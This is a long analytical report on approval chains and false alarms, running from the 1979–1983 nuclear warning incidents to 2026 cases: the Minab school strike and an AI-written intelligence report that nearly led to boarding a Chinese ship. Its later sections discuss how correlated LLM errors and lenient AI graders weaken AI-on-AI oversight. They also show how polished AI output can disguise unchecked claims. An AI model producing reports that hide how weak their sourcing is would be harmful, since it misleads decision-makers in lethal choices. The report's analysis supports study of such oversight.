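NORAD recognised the error much faster than SAC ended its alert. NORAD reported all clear three minutes after the first false missile appeared, but SAC took another 30 minutes to stand down. Hart and Goldwater explain that the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig considers this explanation too generous, since the officers could have ended the incident much earlier without a higher conference.

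The conference also triggered precautions. The Pacific Command's aircraft took off 11 minutes after NORAD had assessed the data as false, and stayed in the air for several hours. At Andrews Air Force Base near Washington, the President's command aircraft taxied into position. The display cleared before it took off, and the senior watch officer ordered the aircraft to hold, according to a White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated two days later.

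A famous story about the November alarm may actually describe this night. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, said Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the President when Odom called again to say other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which points to November, and the National Security Archive accepted that date in 2012. Kimball dates the call to 3 June. The hour fits June better, and so do the numbers, because SAC's display that night went from 200 to 2,020.

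### 6 June 1980: the same fault again

NORAD's engineers returned the computers to their 3 June configuration to reproduce the error and find its source. The error recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, the Pentagon's showed six, and the alternate center's showed 2,020.

Two minutes later SAC again sent crews to start their engines, and the Pentagon convened a missile display conference. NORAD gave its formal "no" about 90 seconds after that, and the conference ended four minutes after the first false display. SAC stayed on alert for another 13 minutes, until the false readings had stopped. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditing arm, counts this as another threat assessment conference. That appears to be a mistake, because the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980),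 written on the day of the incident, places it below that level.

Podvig criticizes SAC for sounding the alarm on 6 June, when everyone knew that the system was producing errors. After the first incident, the posts had agreed to keep a secure telephone line open so that a person could override false computer data. But SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, and Brown's memo of 7 June, in the National Security Archive's collection, confirms that SAC did this even when it knew the data were ambiguous. Bombers on the ground would be easy targets in an attack, and the crews could turn the engines off again after a false alarm.

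Under SAC's old rule, any one display could trigger an alert, even if NORAD's screens were clear. After June, SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds before acting, under most conditions. This was closer to serial approval and would have kept the bombers' engines off on both days. The drawback is that if a direct feed failed during a real attack, more bombers might be caught on the ground.

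### 26 September 1983: Stanislav Petrov

The Soviet alarm of 1983 has no timetable like the one for 3 June. Podvig (2025) warns in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that almost no documents on Soviet nuclear accidents exist, so historians depend on memoirs and interviews. Much of what they know about the 1983 alarm comes from Petrov himself, whom the journalist David Hoffman interviewed in 2006.

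Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the command center for a satellite system that the Soviet military had formally accepted only nine months earlier. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States. In an account reprinted in Intel Today's *On This Day* (2025), Petrov remembered a howling siren and a red screen with the word "LAUNCH", which he stared at for a few seconds without moving. A few minutes later the computer reported more launches, which raised the warning to "missile attack". *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022), which draws on a 1999 Washington Post article, puts the total at five missiles.

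The crew checked the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong. The satellites' visual picture did not confirm any launch. Petrov then reported to the next command post up that he judged the alarm false. Investigators later concluded that the software had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

Petrov gave Hoffman several reasons for his judgment. A surprise American attack seemed unlikely, even in a tense autumn. If the Americans did attack, they would use more than a handful of missiles. The system was also new, and operators knew it gave false alarms. These reasons are sensible, but he gave them more than 20 years later, when he knew he had been right.

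Petrov had no authority to launch missiles or to forbid a launch. He also could not have kept the alarm to himself, because the computer had automatically sent it up the chain. That chain ran from the command post of the early-warning army to the main center of the Air Defense Forces, then to the General Staff, and finally to the political leadership. Podvig thinks that the first alarm reached the General Staff and that Petrov's assessment followed by the same route.

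Even if everyone above Petrov had believed the alarm, Soviet procedure did not call for an immediate launch. The leaders could issue a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to send a launch order. They would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before giving that order. The procedure suited a country that expected enough of its missiles to survive a first strike. The United States was less able to wait. According to Bruce Blair, a nuclear command specialist cited by the National Security Archive, American planners weakened the safeguard of confirming an attack when they built the option of launching under attack into their war plans in the late 1970s.

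Later retellings leave most of this out. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) credits one doubting officer with stopping the Soviets from launching their missiles. Petrov's useful act was to report up the chain, but Cunliffe (2022) writes that he ignored the protocol to report a suspected attack.

Podvig concludes that Petrov's superiors would probably have recognised the alarm as false without him, and that the usual account somewhat exaggerates the danger. His argument about procedure is strong, but the records are thin. We also can't infer from procedure what frightened leaders would have done, and Petrov didn't know either.

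Petrov did not hold a veto as this report defines it, though, because his refusal would have stopped nothing if the General Staff had disagreed with him. He had good judgment and the courage to put it on record, and he influenced the people who could decide.

### Which checks did the work

At first glance, the American and Soviet cases seem to support opposite conclusions about the best protection against false alarms. Separate sensors exposed the error in the United States, which suggests relying on more sources of evidence. In the Soviet Union, one man overruled a machine that had passed every technical check, which suggests relying on a thoughtful person.

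The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. Petrov also had some separate evidence, since the visual picture showed no launch. The American officers also had to use judgment, because a blank sensor display could mean either no attack or a failed sensor. In his memo, Brown specifically noted that the satellites and radars were working normally.

The evidence in the American cases was so good that almost any competent officer would have reached the right conclusion. Petrov's evidence was weaker, and another officer might have read it differently. An organization can install a second sensor at every post, but it can't count on every shift having an officer who would judge weak evidence as Petrov did.

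The number of command posts mattered much less than where each got its information. In November 1979, NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon all displayed the same false attack. Sensor data that reached SAC and the Pentagon without passing through NORAD's display exposed the error. In June 1980, the posts' displays differed, which helped but was a matter of luck. If the chip had sent the same believable number to every post, only the direct sensor feeds would have shown that it was wrong.

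Familiarity with false alarms also helped. Podvig writes that the poor reputation of Soviet warning systems helped reduce the danger, because operators treated a strange signal as a probable malfunction. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the November alarm that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that he found the complacency about them disturbing. Familiarity makes officers less likely to start a war over a false alarm, but also more likely to dismiss a real attack.

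Another Soviet malfunction shows the limits of relying on everyone to use good judgment. In the mid-1970s, about 30 command centers of the missile forces received an automatic order to go on combat alert. All but one recognised it as a mistake. The remaining center put its division on alert, which did not involve launching missiles. Each center could act on its own, so the others' refusals did not prevent the alert. If each of 30 centers independently had a one-in-30 chance of obeying such an order, at least one would obey it about 64 percent of the time.

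### Did the system work?

Hart and Goldwater found the June alarms broadly reassuring because people had "correctly evaluated" the machines' errors and prevented any irrevocable step. They concluded that in a real sense the whole system had worked, that SAC had been prudent to start its engines, and that the country had in no way been close to nuclear war. Brown had concluded much the same in November.

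Sagan read the same events differently in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, a study of accidents and near-accidents in American nuclear forces. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he saw the false warnings as symptoms of deeper faults in the command system's design. Officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape and persuaded themselves that the rest of the system was foolproof. Sagan also asked what would have happened if a Soviet missile test had coincided with a false alarm, or if the two countries had been in a crisis.

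Hart and Goldwater's figures give a rough idea of the odds of such a coincidence. From January 1979 to June 1980, the sensors picked up something possibly threatening about once every four days, so the chance that a half-hour alarm at a random moment would overlap with the start of one of these events was under 1 percent. That estimate would not hold in a crisis, when both sides would be moving forces and officers would be readier to believe what they saw.

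The precautions could also alarm the other side. SAC could shut down bomber engines after starting them, but a Soviet officer who detected the activity could not know that the crews would soon do so. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter after the November alarm that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When reporters asked in 1980 whether an American alert could set off a chain of Soviet and American alerts, a defense official could only express hope that the Soviets had equally good safeguards.

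Sagan also argued that added safety components can cause accidents, because they make a system more complicated and give it new ways to fail. The three American alarms fit this argument well, because all of them arose from checks on the warning system itself. The false attack of November 1979 came from a test of the warning software. On 3 June 1980, the false numbers appeared in a message sent only to show that the lines were working. On 6 June, engineers reproduced the error while trying to diagnose it.

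Yet redundancy also exposed all three false alarms. The direct sensor feeds were extra components, and without them the apparent November attack would have been very hard to dismiss. Whether an extra component helped or caused false alarms depended on how it was connected. The feeds gave officers separate evidence, while the line check used the same circuits and format as a real warning, so one bad chip could turn a check into a false attack warning.

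The senators had concerns despite their reassuring verdict. They noticed an "air of confusion" after the June alarm and wondered whether the officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. They also doubted that any checklist could cover every situation. Podvig suggests that it might have helped if the checklists had let operators report that they did not trust the system and had no idea why it was behaving as it was.

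### Repairs and the next false alarms

After the November alarm, Brown told Carter that the danger of a repeat was gone because a simple rule now barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Four months later, test data was mistaken for real data on two successive days. On 5 March 1980, a radar computer treated a simulated target as real. The next day, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980).

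Test data still entered the live system during the second test, but this time no forces moved. As the rule required, the organisers had notified all users 72 hours ahead, switched on warning lights at NORAD and opened a telephone line between the posts, so everyone recognised the mistake at once.

NORAD eventually moved testing out of the mountain to a separate facility, at a cost of $16 million, according to GAO. It had asked for an isolated test computer before the November alarm, and its superiors had refused for lack of funds.

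After June 1980, NORAD removed the field for the number of missiles from its line-check message. It added software to check that the computer's output matched its input, and a display of what the other posts were receiving. Its commander also took over the release of every outgoing warning. These changes gave NORAD the evidence it had lacked on 3 June, when it could tell SAC that no missiles were coming but could not see why SAC thought they were.

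Hart and Goldwater wanted the people who judged whether the country was under attack to remain separate from those who would respond. They admitted that hardly anyone had studied the question, but they met no one who disagreed.

GAO judged the alarms more serious than the senators had, writing that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". It considered the November and June failures preventable, and blamed faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages. It attributed the warning system's wider problems to divided management and standard-issue computers that were too weak for the job. Because the Joint Chiefs and the Air Force had required NORAD to use those computers, NORAD had put off 49 specific warning requirements indefinitely. GAO expected false alarms to continue because sensors would still detect ambiguous objects, such as the falling rocket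 body of October 1979.

In February 1985, an Air Force officer claimed in Air & Space Forces Magazine that the computers had performed flawlessly since a major test in November 1980. That September, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) told Congress that false events were still occurring. NORAD's computers and those of the other commands still did not process data identically, and the central command post had yet to receive an uninterruptible power supply.

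## Approvals that all rest on one source: two cases from the 2026 Iran war

The duty officers of 1979 and 1980 could dismiss false attack warnings because some of their sensor data had bypassed the fault. In the 2026 war with Iran, U.S. forces at least twice prepared to act on intelligence that was wrong before any approver saw it. On 28 February, the first day of the war, they hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Later that spring they nearly boarded a Chinese ship. The Pentagon has published no findings on either case, so most of the details come from journalists' unnamed sources.

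### Minab: how an old label reached a missile

The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that a wall had separated the two since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. A play area appeared on Google Earth by 2017. Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* points out that the walls were blue and pink and that the school had had an online presence for years.

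The American record of the site did not change. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, and each entry has an office responsible for keeping it current. For Minab, this was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs U.S. operations in the Middle East. The Post's source was not sure which. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, says the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

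One analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its database entry.

The software for developing targets also repeatedly prompted users to re-verify outdated entries, CNN's sources said, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senior commanders bypassed the warnings. Two of the sources told CNN's Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, that they did it for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. As the sources describe them, the warnings concerned the age of the intelligence and did not identify this building as a school. If most of the target list carried the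 same warning, commanders had a good reason to slow down but little reason to look at Minab in particular.

Civilian-harm review, another possible check, had nearly disappeared. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of the strike, conducted with help from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. The headline goes too far, since the officials blamed old intelligence and staff cuts as well as overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people. CENTCOM's team had gone from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site.

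Maven comes next in the chain, but its exact role is uncertain. The Post reported that the war's planners used it to draw up targets, but it may not have suggested this one. The United States had been compiling targets in Iran for decades, and a former senior defense official told the Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list. Planners also added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, and the Post could not determine whether the school was among them.

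Bloomberg reported that Maven cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some CENTCOM staff reportedly expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it flagged nothing for Minab.

People still had to approve the target. Normally, legal advisers review each nomination and a three-star commander approves it, or someone more senior if the target is sensitive. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that reviewers also check planned targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looks odd, they can have computer-vision software compare old and new satellite images. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone asked for that comparison. It is also unclear whether CENTCOM began formal vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence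 official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

Early in the war, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, promised that humans would always make the final decisions on "what to shoot and what not to shoot". Nothing reported about Minab contradicts him, and several people probably had the formal power to stop the strike. But CENTCOM officers reportedly built the coordinates from the DIA's label without checking current imagery, and Just Security notes that a lawyer reading the same label would have found nothing wrong. Minab is one of the errors counted by g in the earlier formula, because no extra reader of the same folder would have caught it.

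However, the mistake was easy to see with sources outside the folder. Albergotti notes that Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings. Anyone with a reason to look elsewhere could have found it without secret intelligence or unusual judgment.

Accounts of the strike differ on the number of missiles and the death toll. Bloomberg reported that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds, while Just Security counts three on the compound. Iranian state media first reported at least 175 dead, according to the Post, and later 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen. Just Security reports that at least 165 schoolchildren, teachers and parents died. Erfan cites lower figures from Bloomberg of more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

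### Who or what was at fault

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists years before a war. Albergotti also argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human analysts.

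The sources are probably right about where the error began, since the label was wrong years before the war and armed forces made this kind of mistake long before they had AI. Just Security compares Minab to the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, when the United States reportedly relied on an outdated map. The claim that AI would have done better is weaker. CENTCOM was using AI, and it didn't catch the error. A language model can find a school in a business directory only if someone has connected it to the directory and prompted it to search.

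Albergotti also compares military AI to self-driving cars, which have some terrible accidents but may be safer overall. That is possible, but *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) studied early military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm.

Just Security suggests that Maven could also have contributed by taking in old DIA labels without verifying them. The software would not have created the error, but it may have "laundered" it by making an unchecked label look like the result of analysis. Bloomberg's report gives this some support. Palantir says that finding bad intelligence was not its job, but some CENTCOM staff reportedly thought its software was doing that. If both accounts are accurate, people were relying on a check that did not exist.

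The speed of the campaign, in which U.S. forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, can't explain the database entry. The school had been separate from the base for about ten years, and the analyst's note was at least six years old. Haste did matter at the end, when commanders bypassed the warnings and lost the last good chance to find the mistake. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs.

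### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon knows more than it has released. According to Cohen, the first two stages of a standard damage assessment indicated within a week of the strike that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Nobody had ordered that stage by early July, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for such a notable strike.

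A U.S. official told Cohen that a separate investigation was supposed to replace the third stage and had to be conducted by people with no role in the strike. This reasoning has some merit, because the DIA would have been reviewing a failure of its own database. But another source said that the investigation and the third stage could have run at the same time.

A general from outside CENTCOM took on the investigation and reportedly submitted findings in April to CENTCOM, which held on to them. The U.S. official said the failures went back years and needed more study. Other sources said CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed, although commanders still ordering strikes could have used the information. In late November, Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

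Without them, outsiders can't tell how many people approved the target, what each person saw, or whether anyone objected. The Minab case therefore shows how a whole chain can miss an error, but not whether a lone objector would have succeeded.

### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the other case for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An intelligence report that circulated through the U.S. military that spring stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military began planning to intercept the ship.

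An analyst at Special Operations Command had produced the report with a chatbot. The analyst queried the chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest, according to Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026). The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026).

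The reformatting may have done as much damage as the original mistake. If the analyst had forwarded the chatbot's answer unchanged, readers could have seen where the claim came from and discounted it. In the usual format, it looked like the work of someone who had weighed the evidence, so even a careful reader could miss what kind of check it needed.

Armed personnel were preparing to board, and military planes were in the air. Ynetnews attributes the advanced preparations to all four of CNN's sources. But Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces CNN's text, which attributes each detail to two sources. Just before the operation, officials "dug deeper into the report", learned that AI had generated it, and found the error about the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

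None of these accounts identifies the officials. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story, also omits their rank, their command and their reason for looking. One person may have had a doubt and pressed it against everyone else's wishes, which would be a single effective veto. But a routine check before boarding a foreign ship might equally have found the problem, or someone may have happened to ask the analyst a question.

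CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The officials presumably learned enough to reject the nuclear claim, but outsiders cannot judge how hard the mistake was to find.

### Going back to the source

Both actions got far along their authorization chains. Neither list of approvers is public, but a missile strike and an armed boarding would each normally need approval at more than one level. In both cases, people passed on a conclusion in a form that hid how weak it was. The form was an old database label at Minab and, for the ship, a polished report that gave no sign of the chatbot's involvement.

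The clearest difference between the cases is that someone checked where the ship report came from before the boarding, while nobody seems to have checked where the Minab label came from before the strike. This fits the nuclear alarms, where access to the sensors' own data mattered more than the number of command posts.

The ship's error was also easier to catch. It was a single, startling claim, and acting on it risked a fight with China, so people were more likely to question it. The school was one routine entry among more than a thousand. A command that re-examines only the intelligence that seems alarming will miss routine entries, and a decades-old list contains many of them.

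One caught mistake is also weak evidence of how often such errors get through. Journalists learned of the ship because people in the military found the mistake and later talked about it. Any errors that nobody noticed in other chatbot-written reports would not have made the news. According to Schuler, CNN found that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems with different safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying AI output.

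Going back to the source is slow, and a small staff can't do it for 1,000 targets in a day. After Minab, the military used more AI for part of that work.

### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Whether this helps depends partly on how often one AI model misses what another has missed. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025) measured something close to this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, comparing the answers of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-matching task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. With four options per question, models choosing randomly among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time.

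Unsurprisingly, models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. More worryingly, the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed. A command that buys the two best models from two suppliers may get less variety than it expects.

The 60 percent figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and it does not apply directly to targeting. The question "is this building a school?" has only one wrong answer, so the relevant measure is how often the second model errs when the first has erred.

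Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, offer a measure that comes closer. Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so raw agreement exaggerates how alike they are. Their measure corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. In simplified form it is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

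where the expected agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would show if their errors were independent. Independent errors give a κ of 0, and identical answers give 1. (The full version uses the probabilities that models assign to each option, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.)

Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right 81 percent of the time and both wrong 1 percent, so they would agree on 82 percent. Suppose instead that they agree on 95 percent. Then κ is 0.13/0.18, or about 0.72. Both must be wrong on 7.5 percent of the questions, which means the second model repeats three-quarters of the first one's errors.

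For two models with the same error rate m on yes-or-no questions, this works out to a simple rule. When the first model is wrong, the second is wrong with probability

m + κ(1 − m)

This rule has the same form as Swain and Guttmann's formulas for people, in which low, moderate and high dependence correspond to a κ of 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2. So for AI checkers, at least, a measured κ could replace the expert guesses in their handbook. The table applies the rule to two models that each err 20 percent of the time.

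| κ | Second model's error rate when the first is wrong | Both wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 12% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 16% |
| 1 | 100% | 20% |

Even at a κ of 0.75, the second model helps a little, but far less than a commander would expect after hearing that two systems had separately cleared the target.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models become more capable. When models graded other models' answers, the graders favored models that resembled them, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. An AI reviewer might be similarly lenient towards a target summary written by a closely related model.

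A model checking its own work may be worse still. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical mistakes either in a model's own output or in a user's message. The 14 models were much better at correcting the user's mistakes than their own, with an average gap of 64.5 percent by Tsui's measure. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the gap. The models could often correct their own errors but needed a prompt to do so, which suggests that how a command sets up a re-review matters a lot.

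These results have limits, partly because some shared "errors" on benchmarks are really mistakes in the answer key. Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5 percent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, contain errors. When the key is wrong, good models will tend to give the same correct answer and be marked wrong, so faulty keys could account for some of the measured similarity among the best models. The models in these experiments are also old by the standards of late 2026, and Tsui's were open models without the extended reasoning that is now common. Today's models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones aren't necessarily independent, and the trend in 2025 was toward less independence.

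### The re-review added to Maven

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies, and help analysts tell whether a building is military or civilian. The military also added more open-source intelligence and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Palantir told Bloomberg that the reassessment would catch inaccuracies "that human review missed".

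Benchmarks like those of Kim and Goel measure only part of this risk. Every model in those tests received the same question, and the question was usually sound, whereas the input at Minab was false. Two models with completely independent errors would both have approved the target if their only information was an entry in which it was listed as a naval facility.

The added open-source material therefore probably helps more than the added model. An AI reviewer that compares the database with current maps and business listings has a real chance of finding a school. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automated comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to examine. A reviewer that only rereads the target folder might notice that an image is seven years old, but the existing software already warned that the intelligence was out of date.

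Commanders bypassed those warnings, and they could bypass the new flags too. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and that the re-review catches 80 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the correct ones. It would flag about 58 targets, of which eight would be wrong. Checking 58 targets properly is much easier than checking 1,000. But six out of seven flags would be false alarms, and a commander in a hurry might soon start assuming they all are.

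Maven also can't correct the authoritative databases. If the re-review catches a stale entry and an analyst drops the target, the entry stays wrong until someone changes it by hand. The next planner to use the database gets the same error and must rely on the software to catch it again.

A flaw in the re-review could affect many commands at once. Every combatant command has Maven, according to a speaker at the Carnegie Endowment who wrote a book on the system. If they all use the same re-review, it could misjudge the same type of building in every region, and a second opinion from another command would not be very independent.

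Palantir has a commercial reason to promote the new checks. According to the summary of Time's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026), civilian protection is now part of the company's sales pitch. CENTCOM could test the checks fairly easily by running the re-review on old target lists with known errors, including the Minab entry as it stood in February, and counting the errors the software finds that human reviewers missed. It should do this with and without the outside sources to see whether the model or the data makes the difference.

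The test would not settle how people respond when the software flags nothing. Before Minab, some CENTCOM staff reportedly took a lack of flags from Maven as a sign that the intelligence was sound, although the software wasn't checking for that. Now it is checking, so the same assumption is more reasonable, and people may be less likely to look for the errors it still misses.

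## Why an approver may set aside a doubt once others have approved

An approver who doubts a target, and learns that four colleagues have already approved it, may reasonably wonder whether they saw something the approver missed. Objecting may also bring trouble, which the approver could leave to a colleague. Economists and political scientists have modelled both reasons for staying silent and tested the models on paid participants, mostly students. In these models, people set their doubts aside because doing so looks sensible, given what they know and the trouble objecting would bring them.

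### Learning from earlier approvals

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) described how people choosing in sequence can reach a point where the next person does best to copy the others, whatever his or her own evidence suggests. They called this an informational cascade. One of their examples is a manuscript submitted to several journals in turn. A referee who hears of an earlier rejection leans toward rejecting it too, and because the first acceptance ends the process, only rejections can accumulate. In a serial authorization chain, the first refusal ends the process, so later approvers see only approvals.

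Take the truck that may be a missile launcher or a drilling rig. Suppose that half of the proposals to strike such trucks are wrongful, and that each approver has some separate evidence and reads it correctly 70 percent of the time. Suppose also that a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a wrongful halt. An approver should then consent only if the odds that the strike is justified are better than nine to one.

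By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, each favourable reading multiplies those odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each doubt divides them by the same factor. One doubt therefore cancels one approval, so a doubter who comes after k approvals faces odds of (7/3)ᵏ⁻¹.

| Earlier approvals | Odds that the strike is justified, after one doubt | Better choice for the doubter |
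| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | Halt |
| 2 | 2.3 to 1 | Halt |
| 3 | 5.4 to 1 | Halt |
| 4 | 12.7 to 1 | Consent |

The doubter should still halt the strike after three approvals but should consent after four, because 93 percent of strikes with that record are justified.

If the sixth approver also has a doubt, there are four favourable readings against two doubts, the odds are back to 5.4 to one, and the strike should stop. But the fifth approver consented without mentioning a doubt, and the sixth knows that the fifth would have consented either way. The sixth therefore learns nothing from that consent, faces the same choice as the fifth, and also consents. Everyone after that is in the same position. If approvers could see earlier doubts as well as earlier consents, the sixth would halt the strike.

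In the simplest version of the model, the two errors are equally bad and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin. If each person's own evidence is right 70 percent of the time, about a quarter of cascades settle on the wrong choice. A long queue is therefore only slightly more accurate than one person deciding alone, who would be wrong 30 percent of the time. Eleven people who pooled their evidence and went with the majority would be wrong about 8 percent of the time.

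The nine-to-one example assumes that the first four approvers report only how the evidence looks to them. If each applied the nine-to-one standard individually, the first would refuse even with a favourable reading, because 7/3 is far below nine. The example fits a chain in which each person answers "does this look right to you?" better than one in which each person decides whether to strike.

It also starts from even odds, though real target lists are presumably better than that. If 950 of every 1,000 proposed strikes are justified, the odds start at 19 to one. A doubt lowers them to about eight to one, so a lone approver should halt. A single earlier approval raises them back to 19 to one, so even the second approver should set the doubt aside.

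### When the approvals repeat one source

If all four earlier approvers repeated one AI output, their approvals count as one. If that output is also 70 percent accurate, the doubter faces even odds, far short of the nine to one needed to approve, and should halt. The output would have to be more than about 95 percent accurate to outweigh the doubt by itself.

Often the doubter can't tell which case applies. Readers of the chatbot-written report on the Chinese ship, for example, could not see where its claim came from. Suppose the four approvers either judged separately or all copied one output. Consent would be the better choice only if the doubter had been almost 99 percent sure, before learning that they agreed, that they had judged separately. The threshold is that high because four separate readers would all approve a wrongful strike less than one time in 100, while four people copying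 one output would do so 30 times in 100.

*When Consensus Acquits* applies similar reasoning to courts. When every judge votes to convict, an honest court and one under outside control look almost the same, so a lone dissent can make a conviction more trustworthy. In capital cases, the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, acquitted a defendant if all the judges voted to convict. A serial chain can't copy this rule directly, because it acts only when everyone agrees. But a commander can treat unanimous approval as weak evidence if the same approvers rarely disagree.

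### How easily a cascade breaks

Bikhchandani and colleagues stressed that cascades are fragile because people join them on very little information. In the truck example, the whole line of approvals depends on four favourable readings, however many signatures follow. One new doubt that everyone can see, or one better-informed person, is enough to make the next doubter halt. A later approver whose own evidence is right more than about 77 percent of the time should act on a doubt even after 20 approvals.

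Conformity that rests on punishment, by contrast, tends to become more rigid as more people conform, and small pieces of news don't shift it. An approver who defers because four colleagues probably know better will change course on seeing a clear picture of a drill, but one who defers because objectors lose their posts may not.

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in 1997 with two urns. One urn held two light balls and one dark, and the other held one light and two dark. The experimenters chose an urn at random, and six participants in turn each looked privately at one ball and then guessed the urn aloud for a small cash prize. If the first two guesses matched, the third participant was more likely to be right by repeating them, even when their own ball suggested the other urn. Cascades formed in about seven in ten of the rounds where they were possible, and some settled on the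 wrong urn.

Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment but changed how they paid participants. Substantial cascades formed when they paid people for matching the others' reports, but people followed their own evidence more often when everyone's pay depended on whether the majority was right. An approver may face either incentive, depending on whether superiors reward agreement or good results.

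Most people are also more stubborn than the theory assumes. Georg Weizsäcker pooled 13 cascade experiments in 2010 and found that the average participant abandoned a private signal only when the odds against it exceeded two to one, while a perfectly calculating participant would have switched at anything above even odds. This stubbornness cost the participants money, but it meant that their choices revealed more private information to those who chose after them. It is hard to say how far this finding applies to a targeting cell, because no participant had to contradict a superior officer.

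### When a refusal would matter

Hiding the earlier approvals does not remove the problem entirely. In 1998 Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published an argument about juries that works even when everyone votes at once. For five approvers with the same evidence and stakes as before, it runs as follows:

1. The strike goes ahead only if all five consent.
2. If any of the other four refuses, the strike stops whatever the doubter does.
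3. The doubter's vote therefore matters only if the other four all consent.
4. If they vote according to their own evidence, four consents mean four favourable readings.
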